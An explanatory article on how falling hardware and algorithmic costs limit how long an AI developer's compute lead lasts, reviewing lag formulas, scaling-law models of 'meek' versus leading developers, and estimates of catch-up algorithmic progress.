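# How falling costs limit a compute lead in AI

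## What a compute lead is and why falling costs could end it

A compute lead is one AI developer's advantage over its rivals in computing power, or compute. Researchers measure compute in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform, or in the dollars those operations cost. A company that can perform ten times as many operations as a rival has a tenfold lead. More compute generally produces a more capable model. The lead may not last, because the compute needed to reach any given ability shrinks from year to year, so a developer with less compute can later match what the leader did with more.

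Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a computer adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Training takes many chips wired together in a cluster. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, and it continues for as long as people use the model.

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the trend held, they wrote, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and only the best-funded organisations could pay for them. But once a result has been achieved, the cost of reproducing it falls over time.

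### Why a fixed result gets cheaper

An early example of falling training costs comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. One common target was 93% accuracy, where a picture counts as correct if the right label is among the classifier's five best guesses. Training a classifier to that level cost $1,112.60 in 2017 and $4.60 in 2021, according to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022), an annual survey from Stanford University. The survey gives the fall as a factor of 223, but its dollar figures imply a factor of about 240, or roughly a factor of four a year. Most of the fall had happened by 2020, when the cost was $7.43, according to the previous edition, AI Index (2021).

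Training to a given performance gets cheaper because newer chips deliver more operations per dollar and because better methods and data reduce the number of operations needed. Researchers usually call the second gain algorithmic progress, and in the ImageNet case it was the smaller of the two. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, looked at a contest with nearly the same accuracy target, in which entrants had cut the cost 184-fold from the organisers' starting figure of $2,323. The number of operations needed had fallen only tenfold. If the two figures cover comparable periods, the remaining factor of about 18 came from better chips, cheaper cloud rental and engineers who learned to keep the chips busy. Some of that gain came from removing waste, which a developer can do only once, so the ImageNet figures are probably a poor guide to how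 fast training gets cheaper in a mature industry.

Language models show the same pattern. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

Hardware is still improving at a good pace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%. At that rate, a fixed amount of computation costs about a third less every year. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

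Algorithmic progress in language models seems to be faster than that, though estimates vary enormously. In a newsletter that Epoch AI published in February 2026, Anson Ho concluded that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. This yearly factor is called catch-up progress when it tracks the least compute anyone needs to match a capability that some model has already reached. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. A developer whose methods are three times as efficient as a rival's needs only a third as many chips to reach the same capability.

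Better chips and better methods also reach rivals in different ways. Anyone can buy a new chip if the seller and the law allow it. A better method spreads only if its inventor publishes it, an employee takes it to another company, or someone rediscovers or steals it.

### How to tell when a follower has matched a leader

The lag is the time between a leader reaching a capability level and a follower reaching the same level. Measuring it requires a fixed scale. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions or tasks, work until the best models get nearly everything right and their scores bunch together at the top. Two indices are meant to avoid this problem by combining benchmarks.

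The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models of different years on one scale. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and rests on a method that Epoch worked out with researchers at Google DeepMind in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The core of it, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, is a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

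Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch fits all three at once to the scores it has collected. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

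Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and other models are scored relative to these two. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Estimates of lag based on the index can be skewed because developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models trail the proprietary leaders.

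The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of current tests. The latest version uses nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company replaces tests when they become too easy for models. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. The index is therefore better for comparing models at one moment than for tracking a capability level over years.

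Comparing models at a single point in time can still provide evidence about cost. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in August that Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, had scored 52 on the index, one point behind two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

### The forecast that the largest clusters decide the race

If capability depends on compute, one would expect whoever builds the largest training clusters to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The clearest statement of this forecast is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* describes AI as an industrial process in which each new model requires a giant new cluster, and soon giant new power plants.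 It predicts that the contest will be "a race to mobilize America's industrial might".

Aschenbrenner's projection starts with the cluster behind GPT-4 in 2022, which he estimated was equivalent to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost roughly $500 million. He projected a cluster of about a million H100-equivalents around 2026 and one of 100 million around 2030, which would cost more than a trillion dollars and draw over a fifth of US electricity production. Data center construction has kept pace with the projection so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the capacity of the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Aschenbrenner also has a financial stake in the outcome. Fortune (2026) reported that he had turned the essay into the investment thesis of a multibillion-dollar hedge fund.

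His full forecast is more careful about who wins than the short version. He thought that AGI would probably need a cluster of about $100 billion or less, and he wrote that "having the most compute will probably still really matter" after AGI. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he credited algorithmic advances with at least half of AI progress, and thought that China could become competitive by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms. In *Lock Down the Labs* he estimated that American companies' algorithmic secrets, if kept, might be worth as much as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. So his claim combines two advantages, chips and secrets. Because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, he expected "far more divergence ahead" between companies, between countries, and between proprietary and open models.

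### The objection, and what defenders of large clusters answer

Falling costs are the main reason to doubt the forecast. A result that only the largest cluster can produce today may be possible on a medium-sized one in a year or two, and on a small one some time after that. A fast follower, meaning a developer that reproduces the leader's result soon afterwards at lower cost, doesn't have to pay, as the leader did, to find out that it can be done.

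Aschenbrenner's own numbers give the objection some support. He assumed that better algorithms were making AI about three times more efficient each year, or half an order of magnitude. At that rate, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a head start of roughly two years on any given result, provided that the follower gets the same algorithms. The estimate depends heavily on that condition, which is why he cared so much about secrecy.

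Followers can also learn from the outputs of the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Ho's Epoch AI newsletter cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. Distillation requires someone to have trained the stronger model first, so by itself it is unlikely to put a developer in front. But a leader that sells access to its model also sells its rivals training material. Ho also mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months using less training compute. If catching up takes this little compute, a compute lead is temporary, and the leader has to keep spending to renew it.

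Defenders of large clusters can argue that efficiency gains also help the leader. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the same advances. The access effect lowers the cost of a given level of performance, and the performance effect raises the performance that a given budget buys. A company that spends ten times as much as its rival still has ten times the effective compute after both adopt an improvement. Large investors have also raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens the gap.

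They can also argue that when AI gets cheaper, people use more of it, perhaps so much more that total compute use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. In that case the clusters would be needed more for running models for customers than for training better ones. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner himself expected inference to eventually take a large majority of AI chips, and noted that Meta had put only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s into its largest training clusters. A company with more chips can serve more customers even when its model is no better than a rival's. Strong demand could therefore keep the data centers full and profitable without helping to keep the follower's model behind.

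### Three questions that are easy to confuse

How soon a follower matches a fixed level of performance depends on the size of the compute lead, how quickly costs fall and how freely methods spread, but not on what the leader has done in the meantime. The ImageNet case shows only this kind of catching up. By 2021, anyone with five dollars could match a result that had cost over a thousand dollars in 2017.

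A follower can match everything the leader has done without ever catching up. If it reaches each level of capability exactly one year after the leader, it will still be a year behind after a decade. To close the gap, it would have to shorten that lag by increasing its spending faster than the leader or by finding better methods, unless the leader reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Past that point, a larger budget adds almost no accuracy, and smaller developers can catch up. Nobody has shown that general AI has such a ceiling, so news that a cheap model has equalled last year's best is weak evidence that the gap is closing.

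Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that if AI systems began to speed up AI research, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He also thought that a two-year lead would leave room to slow down for safety, while a two-month lead would leave none. Someone who accepts this can grant that followers match every result within half a year and still expect the developer with the largest cluster to win.

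The commercial stakes are smaller and vary by use. Pilz and colleagues expect a slight edge to bring disproportionate returns where models compete directly, as they might in trading or law. They add that a company that was first may keep its position through network effects and economies of scale even after losing its performance advantage. If last year's model already works well enough, as in digit recognition, buyers have little reason to pay extra for a few months' advantage.

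## Formal models of how long a lead lasts

How long a compute lead lasts depends on how much more the leader spends and how quickly costs fall for everyone else. Several researchers have modeled this mathematically.

### What a budget buys

Pilz and colleagues break AI development into two conversions. A developer invests i dollars in training compute, and the hardware of the day converts the dollars into b operations. The developer's algorithms then convert the operations into performance p. In symbols, b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so

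p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both conversions improve every year.

On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect (the same performance for less money) is the curve's shift to the left over time, and the performance effect (more performance for the same money) is its shift upwards. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had already drawn this distinction for data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. They examined the intuition that methods that learn from less data would help small firms compete with data-rich ones, and concluded that it was only partly correct.

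Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an imaginary "Capability X", which a model acquires once its performance passes some threshold. As a given budget buys more performance over time, a large investor crosses the threshold first and may have a monopoly on the capability's uses until a company with a moderate budget crosses it too. Eventually an individual can as well, but by then the large investor and the company have both moved on to higher performance. Because a larger budget buys more performance at any given time, the large investor keeps reaching new capabilities first.

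The exception is a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, where performance has a ceiling or where returns diminish so fast that there is effectively a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues think practical ceilings matter as well as technical ones. For example, an app that recognises a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from a model that is better at rare words, even though such a model exists.

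Pilz and colleagues use the term "winner-takes-all effects" for the ways a leader can keep its market after losing its performance advantage. The leader can build its model into a search engine and office software, which makes it harder for customers to switch, or spend its early profits on shutting out competitors. In zero-sum competition, such as trading, even a tiny remaining performance advantage is enough. Tucker and colleagues add that efficiency gains shared by all developers don't change their ranking, so these gains have no effect in a market where only the ranking counts. They also note that the same improvement is worth more to a bigger company, because a 5% rise in user engagement, for example, brings in more money if there are more users.

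The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors. OpenAI published the architecture and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing similar for GPT-4 in 2023, and some large companies design their own chips. These developments widen the gap, while published model parameters and industrial espionage narrow it. The model cannot show which effects are stronger because its curves have no numbers on them.

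### From a compute ratio to a lag

Putting numbers on the lag takes one more assumption, that equal effective compute gives equal capability. Suppose the leader has k times the follower's effective compute on the day it reaches some capability level. If the follower has C, the level requires kC. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor G each year, so after t years it has C × G^t. It reaches the level when G^t = k, which gives

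lag in years = ln k / ln G

G covers everything that raises the follower's effective compute: better algorithms, cheaper chips and any growth in its budget. The table shows the formula's result for three values of G.

| Yearly growth in the follower's effective compute (G) | Lag behind a tenfold lead | Lag behind a hundredfold lead | Lead needed for a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 19 months | 39 months | 18-fold |
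| 16 | 10 months | 20 months | 256-fold |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months | 3,600-fold |

The lag is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, so a leader has to square the ratio to double the lag. At G = 16, going from ten times the follower's compute to a hundred times adds ten months to the lag.

The lowest value of G combines a factor of 1.4 for cheaper hardware with an older estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pre-training about threefold a year. The other two values come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published on its website. They are the median and a weighted average of the yearly falls in the compute needed at different capability levels. Neither includes cheaper chips, and adding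 the same factor of 1.4 would shorten the lags in those two rows by half a month to about two months.

The same analysis includes a small test of the formula, using two Qwen models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The later model used roughly a tenth of the training compute. At G = 60, it should have taken 7.1 months to match the earlier model, and by 7.5 months it had surpassed it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of models, and Alibaba had full access to its own methods, which a rival would not have had.

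Overestimating G distorts the predicted lag more than underestimating it by the same factor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change some of them by close to a factor of ten. If G is estimated at 16, the predicted lag behind a tenfold lead is ten months. If G is actually 160, the lag is a little over five months, and if it is 1.6, the lag is nearly five years.

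If k stays constant, so does the lag. If k grows by a factor d each year, the lag lengthens by ln d / ln G years annually. For example, if a leader starts with a tenfold advantage and doubles the ratio each year against a follower with G = 16, the lag starts at ten months and grows by three months a year, reaching 25 months after five years. By then the leader needs 320 times the follower's effective compute. If k shrinks, the lag shrinks by the same formula.

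When both developers' compute grows faster, the follower's lag shortens even if the ratio between them stays the same. With G at 4.2 and a constant tenfold ratio, the follower is 19 months behind. If both developers also start doubling their budgets every year, G becomes 8.4 and the lag falls to 13 months.

### The argument that small models catch up

Another measure of a lead is how much better the leader's model is on a given day. Diminishing returns make this gap harder to maintain. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that models trained on small, fixed budgets, which they call meek, will approach the performance of the best models even if the leader's spending grows exponentially.

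Their measure of performance is loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came. From research on scaling laws, the measured regularities that link compute to loss, Gundlach and colleagues take the equation

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is the loss that remains however much compute goes in, because text is never fully predictable. The rest shrinks slowly. Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of it.

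The small developer in their example always has $1,000 to spend, which they take to buy about 10^20 FLOP at the start. Algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so its effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year. The leader starts with the same $1,000 but increases its investment 3.57-fold a year, which brings its total growth to about 14-fold. After t years the gap in loss is

gap = 1070 × (3.92^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)

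Both developers begin with about 0.85 of reducible loss. Each year the leader removes about 34% of what remains and the small developer about 19%, so the gap between them grows to about 0.20 after three years and four months. It then narrows to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, because the leader has little loss left to remove while the small developer is still improving.

Gundlach and colleagues find the date of the peak by setting the derivative of the gap to zero:

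years to peak = ln( ln(g_h × g_a × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_a) ) / (α × ln g_i)

The yearly growth factors are g_h for hardware, g_a for algorithms and g_i for the leader's investment. The exponent α is 0.155. The result is sensitive to α, and with an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after nearly a decade.

In this example, the leader is spending about $336 million on training after ten years, which is realistic, but after twenty it would be spending an absurd sum of more than $100 trillion. The conclusion doesn't depend on that growth continuing. When Gundlach and colleagues let the growth in investment slow down or stop after five years, the gap hardly changed, because the leader was already getting so little from extra compute.

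But the lag in this example grows by about eleven months every year, according to the lag formula with d = 3.57 and G = 3.92. After ten years, the small developer will need more than nine further years to match what the leader has at that point. So the leader's margin in loss shrinks to almost nothing while the follower falls further behind in time. Anyone who reports that small models are converging on the best ones has to say whether they mean the margin in loss or the lag in time.

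To make a gap in loss easier to interpret, Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve between loss and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The gap in scores followed the same pattern, rising and then falling. The leader's advantage lasts longer if a task requires five correct answers in a row. They also looked at data on real models, using the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute. There the performance gap seemed constant or growing, but they called the evidence inconclusive.

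Gundlach and colleagues also had doubts about their theory, which describes models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. There is only so much to learn from that text. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded when its attempts succeed, so it can pick up skills that no human text contains. The same may be true of models that learn from data they or other models generate. The researchers are uncertain whether their theory holds in these cases. They also point out that a tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in an ability such as arithmetic, which only a small share of text involves. And where AI systems compete directly, the one with more compute can look for situations that its opponent handles badly. In games, it might keep pulling ahead, at least until both systems get close to perfect play.

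These doubts now apply to a large part of the field. The scaling equation was not fitted to reinforcement learning, which developers rely on heavily, or to agents that carry out long tasks, which attract much of the commercial interest.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues revised the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), showing that the convergence came from using loss as the measure. They imagine two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other, and ask what happens to the difference between their scores on a metric. They call the metric meek if the difference goes to zero in the long run and mighty if it doesn't.

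Any metric with an upper bound is meek if more compute never lowers the score. Both developers' scores approach the same limit, though the slower developer takes longer. Examples include test scores capped at 100% and loss, which has a lower bound instead.

A metric without an upper bound is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (This holds for metrics that grow regularly enough; the exact condition is in the paper.) The $1,000 example shows why log log C is the boundary. Each year the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by about 1.37 for the small developer and 2.64 for the leader. The difference between the two logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio settles at about 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns a constant ratio into a constant difference, here about 0.66. The gap therefore settles at a constant size on a metric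 that grows like log log C, and it never closes on one that grows faster.

Log log C grows extremely slowly, and most unbounded measures of interest grow faster. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that the general capability scale underlying benchmark scores rises in proportion to log C. If so, a leader whose compute ratio to the follower keeps growing will continue to extend its lead on that scale, even as both developers approach 100% on any particular test.

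They illustrate the difference with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals, such as after every few hours' worth of human work, and wants it to be correct as often as possible. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so over time she will notice less and less difference between the most expensive models and cheap ones. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can finish with a tolerable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so he will keep getting more from the models with the most compute.

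With the constants in the paper's appendix, the leader's advantage on one-hour tasks eventually shrinks, while its advantage in the length of task it can complete keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the length of task the best models complete half the time doubles every seven months, and that a developer on a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed, with both starting level at GPT-4's release in March 2023. After three years, the leader's model succeeds about 75% of the time on one-hour tasks and the small developer's about 42%. After ten years, the figures are 99.97% and 97%, so an engineer who checks her code regularly has little reason to pay extra for the leader's model. By then, the leader's model can complete tasks of about 14,000 hours half the time, compared with 67 hours for the small developer's. Fogelson and colleagues describe these curves as stylised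 rather than as forecasts.

Both engineers are comparing the same two models, so they find the same lag. After ten years, the small developer is where the leader was after five and a half, whichever metric they use. As long as a metric keeps rising with compute, equal scores mean equal effective compute, so the choice of metric changes the size of the gap but not its length in time. The choice of metric also determines whether a lead of four and a half years is worth anything.

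One metric can be bounded while a closely related one is not. The share of questions a model gets right can't exceed 100%, but the number of nines in its reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) has no upper limit. On the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, even halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A company that needs an adequate content filter can ignore the extra nines, but one that runs an unsupervised system millions of times a day may need them. In chess, extra computing power no longer matters against humans, because a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, but it still matters against another chess engine.

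Fogelson and colleagues leave rankings out of their framework. If a government contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it even when the margin is too small to matter for any other purpose. This is the zero-sum case that Pilz and colleagues had in mind, and convergence on a bounded metric doesn't help the runner-up. The theorems also concern the very long run. Gaps on meek metrics rise before they fall, and the outcomes people care about could be decided before the gaps close.

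### When the follower learns from the leader

In all the models so far, the follower's efficiency improves at a rate that doesn't depend on the leader. In practice followers learn from leaders, which changes the calculation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries to study how long a pause in AI development could hold. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap each month. The follower therefore gains more from diffusion when the gap is wide, because there is more to copy.

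If the leader stops, the follower approaches quickly at first and then slows down. With a constant speed of research, it needs

months to catch up = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. The more the follower depended on copying, the longer this is compared with the original lag. In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and it takes twelve months to draw level. The simple lag formula would give six, because it assumes that the follower can keep up its pace without anyone ahead of it.

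If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed v, the gap settles at (v − a) / δ, where the follower's total speed equals the leader's. Dividing by v gives the lag, which can never exceed 1/δ. With Gan's δ of 10.6% a month, the limit is about nine and a half months. A larger cluster would let the leader move faster and open a wider gap in capability, but the follower would also copy faster. In the lag formula, by contrast, the lag grows without limit as the compute ratio grows. Which model is more accurate depends on how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader, which Gan doesn't measure. He chose his parameters to fit the lag and catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

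Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, apply a similar idea to a game in which developers invest to beat each other on public rankings. They prove that all gaps vanish if returns to investment diminish towards zero and those who trail keep closing at least a fixed share of the gap. A gap remains in Gan's model because the leader never runs out of progress to make, whereas the leader in this game eventually does. They note that gaps can persist if developers' total investments diverge or if some developers are permanently better at turning money into capability. Someone who thinks large clusters give a lasting lead would already predict something close to these conditions, so the theorem doesn't refute that view. Ratings on one popular leaderboard did converge between 2024 and 2026, but Raman and colleagues do not claim that their mechanism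 was the cause.

### What the models take as given

Models like these are useful for checking whether a set of claims is consistent. For example, if the leader's compute ratio is growing, the lag can stay constant only if G is also rising or there is a good deal of copying. The models can also be used to identify which facts would settle a dispute, but those facts have to come from elsewhere. Some of the assumptions the models share are doubtful.

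One assumption behind the lag formula is that an improvement multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with older and newer methods. The most important change was the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. It cut the compute needed to reach a fairly easy target by a factor of 7.9, and a harder target by a factor of 29. They extrapolate that the gain was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute. So k in the lag formula can grow even when the ratio of budgets stays fixed, because the leader gets more out of each new method.

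It is hard to say how much weight this deserves, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the results for larger models are extrapolations. The finding that small developers gained relatively little also seems to conflict with estimates of G as high as 16 or 60. This is probably partly because the experiments dealt mainly with the architecture and basic training of models up to 2023, while the higher estimates also count later stages of training and whatever small models learned from the outputs of larger ones. If so, a high G partly reflects the leaders' own work, as in Gan's model, and it could fall if leaders found a way to keep that work to themselves.

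Secrecy could reduce the shared rate of progress more directly. Fogelson and colleagues accept that leading companies may keep some of their methods and data private, which would slow small developers. Their long-run result still holds as long as some progress, however little, reaches everyone. But it doesn't show whether a lead lasts one year or five, because that depends on how much of the progress is shared.

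The growth of the leader's budget is also an assumption. Fogelson and colleagues note that it can continue only while revenue rises fast enough to pay for it. If revenue grows too slowly, the compute ratio may shrink, and the follower would then catch up even on measures that have no ceiling.

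## Measured falls in the training compute needed for a given capability

The lag formula depends on how fast the follower's effective compute grows, and the hardest part of that growth to measure is the contribution of better methods and data. Estimates of how much these reduce the training compute needed for a fixed capability range from a factor of about 1.6 to a factor of about 60 per year. Some of that spread is noise, but much of the rest arises because the studies measure different things under the name "algorithmic progress".

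### From image classifiers to language models

The most direct method is to train old and new designs to the same target and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later designs, mostly from public code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, 79.1% with five guesses per picture. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half as many operations. The required compute had halved about every 16 months, a fall by a factor of 1.7 a year.

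The measured gain still depended on the researchers' choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how strongly each batch of pictures changes the network, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs two- to fourfold.

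Retraining hundreds of language models would have cost too much, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics. They collected test results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of English text. They started from a scaling law in which a model's loss L depends on its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training data:

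L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both grow exponentially with the calendar year. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. They compared about 90 versions of this model by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of a little under three each year, and by a factor of about 22,000 over the whole period. Growth in raw compute contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods did.

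Three times a year became the standard figure, but it covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and to reason at length. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any one time. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, has called this assumption clearly false. In his February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, he wrote that correcting for it might make the growth rate up to nine times slower, and he gave a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

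The later paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured capability on the combined scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of by loss. According to Ho's review, the paper's main method showed the training compute needed for a given capability falling by a factor of 6 a year. A different regression gave a factor of 20, and a direct comparison of models gave a factor of 10, with individual results ranging from 2 to 400.

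### An estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Aaron Scher published in December 2025, estimates the fall in training compute without using a scaling law. Scher took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, corrected a few of them, and matched them with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, he listed the models that had reached it and kept only those that had used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. These models form the compute frontier for that score. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates, and the line's slope gives the yearly fall.

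| Score reached | Models on the compute frontier | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
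| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6× |

The frontier for a score of 65 contained only one model, so that score has no line. The median of the twelve slopes is a 16-fold fall per year, so the required compute halves every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean on the logarithmic scale, choosing the weights by judgement and giving no weight to scores of 50 or higher. This mean was a 57-fold fall per year, which he rounded to 60.

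The weighted mean depends heavily on the row for a score of 45. Without that row it drops to about 25, while the median stays at 16. The first model to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. The gap was large because Grok 3 had used a lot of compute for what it could do, not because, as Scher pointed out, anyone had made training ten times more efficient in that week.

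The method is also more sensitive to underestimates of compute than to overestimates. If Epoch AI underestimates a model's compute, the model is likely to end up on the frontier and steepen the line. An overestimate usually has no effect, because the model drops off the frontier. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200 times a year because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong. When Scher used only the most reliable compute estimates, the median rate was 13 times a year and the weighted mean was 47.

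His own estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, is a fall of about 20-fold in the required compute over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

### The dispute over the estimate

One commenter on the analysis thought the slopes varied too much for the method to be reliable. With the most reliable compute estimates, the slopes ranged from 1.15 to more than 19,000 times a year, and with all the available estimates one was in the quadrillions. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any particular number, but that even the lower results were mostly above the three times a year he had believed before. Eleven of the twelve slopes in the table are above three, which is decent evidence that catch-up progress is faster than he had believed, though errors in the compute estimates probably make the slopes too high.

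The same commenter suspected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median was still 16, but the weighted mean fell to 44. The commenter withdrew the claim but noted that removing only two models had changed the mean a lot.

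Scher agreed with two further criticisms, that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time. He also acknowledged that the index included tests of agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, and that hardly anyone was training models for such work in 2023. All of this makes later models look more efficient than they are, though neither side could say by how much.

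Scher and the commenter did not settle how to treat reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The commenter argued that training compute used to be a good proxy for total cost, but that these models replace some of it with inference compute. Scher regarded reasoning as a real advance in methods, like the transformer. He was mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse, where the running cost of a single task hardly matters, and cited a paper in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The commenter thought the cost does matter for economically useful tasks.

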